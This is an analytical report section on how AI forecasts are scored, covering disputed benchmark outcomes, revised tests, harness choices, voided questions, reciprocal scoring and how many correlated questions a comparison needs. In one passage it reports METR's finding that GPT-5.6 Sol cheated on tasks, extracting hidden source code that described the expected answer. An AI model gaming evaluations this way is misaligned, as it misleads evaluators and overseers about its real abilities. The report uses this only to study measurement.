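Hit rates by subject have the same weakness. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, the authors scored 75% on industry, with half credit for partial hits, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. They may understand AI companies better than governments and dealmakers, or they may have chosen easier questions about companies. They also say their misses were usually wrong more about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. This hadn't happened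 when they graded the prediction a year later, but it did afterwards.

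## Who decides whether a forecast came true?

A skill score is only as reliable as the outcomes that go into it, so readers need to know who decided those outcomes and whether anyone else can check them. OpenAI itself judged that it had built its research intern, and two outsiders who graded the 2016 survey's forecasts disagreed about which tasks AI had achieved.

### Four kinds of outcome

The table lists the outcomes used in AI forecasting from the easiest to check to the hardest.

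| Kind of outcome | AI example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| A public test or proof that anyone can rerun | A computer-checkable proof of an open mathematical problem | The result itself |
| A private test run by an outside body | A score on FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI | The method and a few sample questions |
| A figure that only the developer holds | OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are | Only that OpenAI published the figure |
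| A judgement about meaning | Whether a task is "feasible" or a system is "AGI" | The judge's reasons |

Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, 17 of which now have solutions. For solutions from its own runs, it links to any published proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Readers who distrust Epoch AI can run the check themselves. A valid proof doesn't show how much help the AI had, so Epoch AI also links to any public transcripts of the attempts.

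Some test makers keep their questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, only 12 of the benchmark's 338 problems are public, and OpenAI helped fund the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information, so the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

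When a developer keeps a figure private, question writers often ask what the company will report. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* asked whether OpenAI would report a score of "High" or above for an AI system's ability to persuade. Anyone can look up what OpenAI reported, but forecasters are then partly predicting the company's decisions, and the company itself determines how the question resolves.

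People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a forecast came true if they define its terms differently. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform professionals at a limited cost, so a future system could meet one definition but not the other.

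Researchers prefer outcomes that are easy to check. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) note in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that research on forecasting is effectively limited to clearly defined events with numerical probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Questions that resolve quickly and clearly may have little to do with what policymakers need to know, while the most relevant ones can take decades to resolve. That helps explain why so many scored AI forecasts are about benchmarks, although the meaning of a benchmark score can also change after people have forecast it.

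### When the measurement changes

The AI Digest respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 would be 88%, and the organisers recorded 80.9%. In late February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a specific function name that the problem description didn't mention.

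That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10% and doubted that flawed problems were keeping scores from rising above about 80%. But the audit also found a fault that raises scores. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

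Nobody has published the record holder's score on the 418 problems without a known flaw, but it must lie between 77%, if the model solved all 82 flawed problems, and 97%, if it solved none of them. If it solved 31 of them, its score on the rest was 89%, almost exactly what the respondents had predicted (our arithmetic). The respondents forecast the published score, so 80.9% is still the right outcome for scoring their forecasts, but the seven-point error is poor evidence that they expected too much of the models.

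OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. An automated review identified 200 broken tasks and human engineers identified 249, so the count depends on who reviews the tasks. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones (our arithmetic). OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral auditor, although it published examples that others can inspect.

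FrontierMath needed even more repairs. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an item on a news aggregator, scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The corrections would therefore probably have mattered less for a forecast of which company would lead than for a forecast of a particular score.

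The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, only 0.7 points below the outcome of 40.7% on the old problems. If the corrections had raised that outcome by five points, the error would have been about eight times as large, and the skill score against the original starting value of 2% would have fallen from 0.98 to 0.87 (our arithmetic). Epoch AI has kept the old version available, so an analyst can still take the starting value and the outcome from the same set of problems.

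Another problem with this forecast is that different organisations measured the starting score and the outcome. The starting score of about 24% for o3 came from OpenAI, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%. People who answered after OpenAI announced o3 overestimated the final result by about 10 points. If they had added an expected gain to the starting score, the gap between the two measurements would explain about half of their error. Using 18.7% as the no-change forecast raises their skill score from 0.40 to 0.55 (our arithmetic).

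OSWorld's tasks changed while the forecast was running. Epoch AI found that a major update in July 2025 had altered most of the task instructions, and that the benchmark's makers had since changed another 10%. Xlang's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* announced that the revised tasks were in the "same place as before", so people who downloaded OSWorld before and after July got different tests from the same address. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites. In one, the model has to find a cheap New York hotel on TripAdvisor, and the scoring program looks for exact elements of the page, so the task could become impossible if the site is redesigned. An analyst may be able to recover the old task files but not the old versions of these websites.

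Fixing faulty tasks improves a benchmark, but it can also raise scores when AI has not improved. This may explain some of the rise in OSWorld scores from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which lowered the respondents' skill score on OSWorld from 0.85 to 0.74 (our arithmetic).

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that one set of results can produce very different scores. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon at 50% success in three ways.

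| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the affected attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap represents about a year and a half of progress (our arithmetic). METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so there is little evidence about horizons that long.

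The choice of how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating could decide whether Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 beats the trend, which requires a result above 22 hours. If the cheating counts as success or is left out, her forecast would already have beaten the trend by June. Under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't hold the record, because METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The standard rule is preferable because METR adopted it before seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

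### One model, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between moves.

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize uses it for every company's models so the scores are comparable, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed.

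OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh after every move, which the products people use don't do. Changing the two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

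Suppose an expert survey predicted a best score of 50%, a developer predicted 95%, and neither named a harness. The table scores these invented forecasts by absolute error.

| | Outcome of 62.7% (Standard) | Outcome of 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's error | 12.7 points | 49.9 points |
| Developer's error | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Developer's skill against the survey | −1.54 | 0.90 |

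The choice of harness determines whether the survey or the developer wins, and the margin is clear either way, because the midpoint between their forecasts, 72.5%, lies between the two possible outcomes. If the survey forecast had been 20% and the developer's 50%, the developer's would have been closer with either harness, and the choice would have affected only the size of its lead. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether any model would reach 80%, the ranking always depends on how a disputed outcome is resolved, unless both forecasts gave the same probability.

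The fair outcome depends on what the forecasters meant. The Standard score better suits predictions about how models compare under equal conditions, and the adapter score better suits predictions about what a company's product can do. Either way, the starting value has to come from the same harness as the final score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with clear labels.

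### Questions that become impossible to settle

The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its rating system, so the organisers declared the question void.

The judges could have resolved the persuasion question as "no". The Metaculus version asked whether OpenAI would *report* a score of High or above, and OpenAI no longer rates persuasion, so the literal answer is "no". Counting the AI Digest question the same way would lower the Brier score for all four risk ratings to 0.233 and raise the skill score against even odds from −0.03 to 0.07 (our arithmetic). Whether the respondents did better than a coin flip on OpenAI's ratings therefore depends on how the judges treat the discontinued category.

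Voiding questions can bias a comparison if events that don't happen are voided more or less often than events that do. If voiding is unrelated to what would have happened, it causes no systematic bias. Suppose a forecaster who expects fast progress gives each of 20 events an 80% chance, a survey gives each a 20% chance, and ten happen. The table shows our calculations.

| Questions the judge voids | Fast forecaster's Brier score | Survey's Brier score | Fast forecaster's skill |
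|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Two that happened and two that did not | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Four that did not happen | 0.265 | 0.415 | 0.36 |
| Four that happened | 0.415 | 0.265 | −0.57 |

A developer might cause the bias in the last row by dropping a risk category just before its model reached an embarrassing level. Nothing suggests that OpenAI dropped persuasion for that reason, but dropping it meant that a forecaster who had expected the higher rating could never receive credit for that forecast.

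Forecasts that depend on a condition tend to produce the opposite bias. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, and OpenAI's 2026 training pause may have broken that assumption. If full automation of AI research still arrives in 2027, people will count the forecast as a success despite the pause. If it doesn't, the forecasters can reasonably argue that the condition failed and the question is void. Each response makes sense on its own, but together they remove only failures from the record.

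To avoid this, a judge should decide, without looking at the outcome, whether the condition held. If it didn't, the judge should void the forecast, whether it succeeded or failed. The judge needs a definition of a slowdown written in advance. OpenAI's August cut to Astra training would count as a slowdown under a rule about the company's largest models, but might not under a rule about its total computing power.

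Another solution is to ask forecasters how likely a slowdown is. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown 25% likely, has an overall forecast of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. Evaluators can score that forecast whatever the companies do. It is also fairer to compare this overall forecast with a survey that simply asked experts what would happen, since their answers should already allow for slowdowns.

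### Letting a panel vote

Some of the most important questions have no agreed measurement, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried settling one by opinion. It gave LEAP's panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The institute then asked the panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened.

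The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a 23% *chance*. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

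The blogger titotal worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Under squared error, which the institute uses for this question, the panelist's best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

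Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. The calculation also works backwards. A panelist who made the same assumptions about the vote and answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance (our arithmetic).

Probably few panelists reasoned this way. The question ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, while others predicted the vote. The average therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

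By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the question, arguing that a direct one about "rapid progress" would have no objective answer to score in 2030. They also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on several kinds of evidence. titotal accepts that the mistake affects only one of 18 questions, but would have asked for the experts' own probabilities first, then added questions about the vote so that the forecasts could be scored.

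Bouchard also criticised the choice of scenarios, because even the slow one involves a lot of progress and none describes stagnation. If AI hardly improved before 2030, the panel would still have to choose "slow" as the closest match. A forecaster who expected stagnation and one who expected the slow scenario would then get the same score. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025, which suggests that panelists may not agree on which scenario matches 2030, even in hindsight.

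Using such a vote to compare developers with experts would also mean that the experts were judging their own forecasts. Even honest experts may be inclined to see moderate progress if they had predicted it. The vote is also due after LEAP's planned three years end, so somebody may have to reconvene the panel, and the members who return may not be typical of those who made the forecasts. Judges who had made no forecasts would be more credible.

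### Reciprocal scoring

The panel for LEAP's question votes after seeing what happens, but reciprocal scoring doesn't wait for events. As Karger and colleagues describe it, an organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the median forecast of another. If one team's median for an event in 2050 is 30% and a member of the other team predicted that it would be 35%, the squared error is 0.0025. The forecasters can learn their scores within days, even if the question is about the middle of the century or will never have an objective answer.

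The idea goes back to a thought experiment by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which entrants in a newspaper beauty contest win by guessing which faces the other entrants will choose. Karger and colleagues want a contest in which each team can best predict the other by looking for the truth, because the other team is doing the same. They admit that this takes careful rules, since the teams could also do well by colluding or by settling on an obvious answer that takes little effort. When the rules work, no forecaster can gain by being the only one to abandon the honest strategy.

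One objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement instead of truth. Good rules can prevent collusion, but they can't correct a mistake that both teams share. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system winning Olympiad gold by 2025. If an organiser had used reciprocal scoring with 2.3% as the other team's median, a forecaster who said 2% would have scored better than one who said 50%, whether or not an AI system won gold.

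| Forecast | Squared error against the other team | Squared error against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Almost 0 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Reciprocal scoring would have given the first forecaster a nearly perfect score, although the second was much more accurate (our calculations). It would be especially unfair to developers, because someone at an AI company who knew that an unreleased model was close to gold would score best by hiding that knowledge and predicting what less informed people believed.

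Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scores a silver standard, compared with the gold standard of real outcomes, and don't claim that agreement proves accuracy. They would trust the scores only where they have been shown to reduce errors or predict things that can be checked. They report that reciprocal scores and scores based on real outcomes are highly correlated, at least over short periods. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list measures of this kind among several ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. The scores can therefore help decide whose forecasts to take seriously, but they can't show whether developers or experts were right about AI.

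### Writing a question that will hold up

A few more lines in the question could have prevented most of these disputes. A question about ARC-AGI-3, for instance, should specify the semi-private games and the harness, and name ARC Prize's leaderboard as the source. A question about a METR time horizon should give the success rate, the version of the task suite and the treatment of cheating. It should also cover what happens if the organisation revises the test or stops running it. One reasonable rule is to use the original version as long as anyone still runs it, and otherwise the last score published before the change.

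The question should also name a judge who has made no forecast and doesn't work for a company whose results are at stake. If only the developer has the data, the judge can ask an outside auditor to inspect it or, if that isn't possible, label the outcome as self-reported. Where the criteria include a word like "feasible", several judges can decide separately and publish how often they disagreed.

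Older forecasts rarely come with such rules, so an analyst who scores them should calculate the result for every outcome that a reasonable judge could defend. If many questions are in dispute, the analyst can find the limits with two calculations, one that settles every disputed question in the first forecaster's favour and one that settles them all in the second's. The AI Digest respondents beat a no-change forecast on OSWorld under either published outcome, so that result is fairly safe from this dispute. The invented developer's skill score on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from −1.54 to 0.90, and an analyst who finds a range like that should not name a winner.

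## How much can a few related outcomes show?

A skill score can rest on less evidence than the number of questions suggests, even when nobody disputes the outcomes. ChatGPT achieved five tasks on the 2022 AI Impacts list at once, so a forecaster who had expected all five earlier than the survey did gained on five questions from a single release.

Models' test scores show how widely an improvement can spread. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined the scores of 96 model configurations on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies.

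A comparison of forecasters depends on whether the surprises are correlated. If everyone expects the next model to do better on all 12 benchmarks, nobody is surprised when it does. Zhu found that the main factor behind the scores followed the models' release dates, and forecasters can anticipate that kind of steady progress. But predictable progress probably doesn't explain all of the correlation. Zhu reports that in another researcher's data, allowing for the models' size lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48.

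### Counting related questions

To compare a forecaster with a survey, an analyst can subtract the forecaster's error from the survey's on each question. If these differences are independent and each has variance V, the average over n questions has variance V/n. If every pair of differences has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times larger. The questions are then worth only this many independent ones:

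Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The AI Impacts list has 32 questions. If the correlation r between their outcomes is 0.3, they are equivalent to 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.3), or about three, independent questions. There seems to be no published estimate of r for AI forecasts, so the table shows our calculations for several values.

| Number of questions | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
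| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, which is unrealistic. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations for all the pairs it examined, but the correlation between a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and reports correlations that are mostly strong within clusters of similar tests, but weak or negative between capability and safety tests. If the 32 questions formed four unrelated groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would be equivalent to about ten independent questions instead of three.

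Metaculus handles the problem by giving related questions less weight. For example, it once asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. The outcomes were related because the disease would either spread to many of the countries or stay contained. For a group of N logically related questions, Metaculus proposed giving each a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three questions together count as 1.5 and 32 would count as 4.9. The choice of weights is partly subjective, but it can affect rankings a lot. One AI system in a 2024 tournament rose from 13th to 6th among the AI systems after reweighting, partly because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms no longer counted in full.

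Correlated outcomes weaken the evidence most when a forecaster's probabilities are always above the survey's or always below them. If a forecaster gives higher probabilities than the survey on two questions, the differences in squared error have the same correlation as the outcomes. The correlation changes sign if the forecaster is higher on one question and lower on the other. Suppose the outcomes of 32 equally uncertain questions have a correlation of 0.3, and the forecaster is above the survey on half of them and below it by the same amount on the rest. The correlations then almost cancel, and the questions provide as much evidence as about 46 independent ones (our arithmetic). A short list of AI questions can therefore show more about who knows which abilities will come first than about who is right on the overall speed of progress.

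### Testing the difference

A fair test takes the difference between the two forecasters' errors on each question and averages those differences across questions. This removes the effect of difficulty that both forecasters faced. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, using differences halves the variance of the comparison.

The analyst then sorts the questions into groups that are likely to move together and draws groups at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set has as many groups as the original. The analyst averages the differences in the new set, then repeats the drawing and averaging thousands of times. If the range containing the middle 95% of these averages includes zero, the data don't show convincingly that either forecaster is better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls resampling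 whole groups the standard remedy for clustered data.

Treating related outcomes as independent can be a serious mistake. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error, which measures uncertainty in the average score, about three times as large. The test therefore provided about as much information as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions.

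This invented example has 50 questions in five groups of ten. Each side gives the same probability to all ten questions in a group, and all ten have the same outcome.

| Group | Outcome | Survey | Forecaster | Survey's error minus forecaster's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark records | All happen | 30% → 0.49 | 70% → 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Company revenue | All happen | 50% → 0.25 | 70% → 0.09 | 0.16 |
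| Public opinion | None happen | 20% → 0.04 | 20% → 0.04 | 0 |
| AI laws | None happen | 10% → 0.01 | 30% → 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Driverless taxis | None happen | 30% → 0.09 | 50% → 0.25 | −0.16 |
| **Average** | | **0.176** | **0.112** | **0.064** |

The forecaster's skill score against the survey is 1 − 0.112/0.176, or 0.36. Treating the 50 questions as independent gives an interval of about 0.01 to 0.12 for the average difference, which would suggest that the forecaster was better. Resampling the five groups instead gives an interval of −0.10 to 0.26, and the survey scores better in 22% of the resamples. Without the benchmark group, the forecaster's skill score would be −0.21.

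Even the wider interval is too narrow, because five groups are too few to resample reliably. Metaculus found that resampling becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten observations. For one AI system with five questions' worth of data, resampling gave an interval of −4 to 10 points, while a t-test, which allows more for small samples, gave −115 to 130. A t-test on the five group averages in the example gives an interval of −0.21 to 0.34.

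Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test, which is also based on the difference between two forecasters' errors. It suits regular series such as monthly inflation forecasts because it allows for correlation between nearby months. It assumes that the difference's average, variability and correlations are stable over time, and the usual version needs a long series. A list of AI questions about different subjects has no natural order, and the average difference may change if one forecaster improves faster than the other.

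The method in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* lets the difference change over time, and analysts can check the result whenever new outcomes arrive. But this flexibility requires more data. In the simulations of a student thesis, *Assessing the Benefits of SAVI Methods for Macro Data* (2023), the method needed more than twice as much as the Diebold–Mariano test to have the same chance of detecting a real difference.

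### When the reference is almost perfect

A skill score is especially unstable when the reference's error is close to zero. Suppose a survey gives each of 20 unlikely events a 1% chance and a forecaster gives each a 3% chance. If none happens, the survey's error is 0.0001, the forecaster's is 0.0009, and the skill score is −8. If one happens, the errors are 0.0491 and 0.0479, and the skill score is 0.02.

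Resampling can't make the ratio of errors reliable. If one of the 20 events happened, 36% of the resamples would leave it out and give a skill score of −8, while the rest would give between 0.02 and 0.04. The interval for the plain difference in error runs from about −0.001 to 0.005, which correctly suggests that the two forecasts were almost equally good (our arithmetic). When the reference's error is this small, the analyst should report the difference and leave out the skill score.

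### How many questions would be enough?

Suppose each event has a 50% chance of happening, the forecaster correctly says 50%, and the survey says 30%. The survey's error exceeds the forecaster's by 0.24 if the event happens and falls short of it by 0.16 if it doesn't. The average advantage is therefore 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.20. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, the analyst needs

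n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 / 0.04)² ≈ 196

independent questions. The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps between the survey and the true probability of 50%.

| Survey's distance from the truth | Forecaster's expected skill score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.04 | 785 |
| 20 points | 0.14 | 196 |
| 30 points | 0.26 | 87 |
| 40 points | 0.39 | 49 |

If the questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups, detecting the 20-point gap would take about 73 groups, or 730 questions. If every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.3, no number of questions would be enough.

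Miller uses the same formula for tests of AI models. In his worked example, detecting a difference of three percentage points requires 969 questions. He puts the variance of the difference at 1/9, but his stated assumptions imply 1/12, which would lower the number to about 727 (our arithmetic). Either number is far larger than any set of resolved AI questions that experts and rival forecasters have both answered.

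Simulations lead to a similar conclusion. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probabilities, with others whose forecasts contained random errors. Even with 100 independent questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the difference in scores was statistically significant less than half the time. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average would beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

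In the early 2026 round of its contest between professionals and AI systems, Metaculus found the professionals ahead by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −2.37 to 4.87. If their true lead were 1.25 points, we calculate that the organisers would need about 1,650 such questions for an 80% chance of confirming it.

### From the next year to the next decades

If a forecaster did have a well-tested lead on questions about the next year, some of that skill would probably carry over to longer periods. Paying attention to base rates, revising beliefs when evidence arrives and avoiding overconfidence should help over any period.

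Long-run change is made up of short-run changes. Suppose one forecaster expects a measure of AI ability to double every four months and another expects it to double every seven. The first predicts an eightfold rise over one year and a 64-fold rise over two, while the second predicts a 3.3-fold rise and an 11-fold rise. As long as growth continues at a steady rate, the forecaster who was closer after one year will probably be closer after two.

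Research on how accuracy changes with forecast horizon is of little help. Prieto saw no clear decline over about two years in the Metaculus AI Progress tournament, but his data don't rule out a large one. His 95% interval for the change in logarithmic score ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, we calculate that the score could have fallen by as much as 0.7 for each extra year, which is as large as the forecasts' average score. Even if overall accuracy stays level, the most accurate forecasters may not remain the same.

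Long-range forecasts of AI have a discouraging record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. Most such predictions were informal and had vague targets, so they may be weak evidence about careful forecasters today. But Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated on whether a model will pass 90% on a named benchmark may be badly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence.

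The most important reason for doubt is that the process behind the outcomes may change. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything until 2028, but one expects AI to speed up its own development after that and the other expects progress to stall. Their scores will be identical until 2028, however many questions they answer. Sarma and colleagues describe possible causes of both kinds of change. Automated AI research could compress years of progress into months, while developers may use up the supply of high-quality public text for training between 2026 and 2032. Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict, for example by attracting investment.

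This could explain why AI Digest respondents who expected human-level AI early predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it late. It could also explain why the 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views about long-run risk. But both results come from small sets of related questions, so they could also have missed a real link.

Short-run questions help most when the rival long-run views imply different answers. If the fast view gives an event a 60% chance of happening by a certain date and the slow view gives it 20%, seeing it happen triples the odds in favour of the fast view, and seeing the date pass without it halves them. If three independent events like this all happened, the odds would be multiplied by 27. But if one new model caused all three, and both views had expected them to arrive together or not at all, the odds would only triple.
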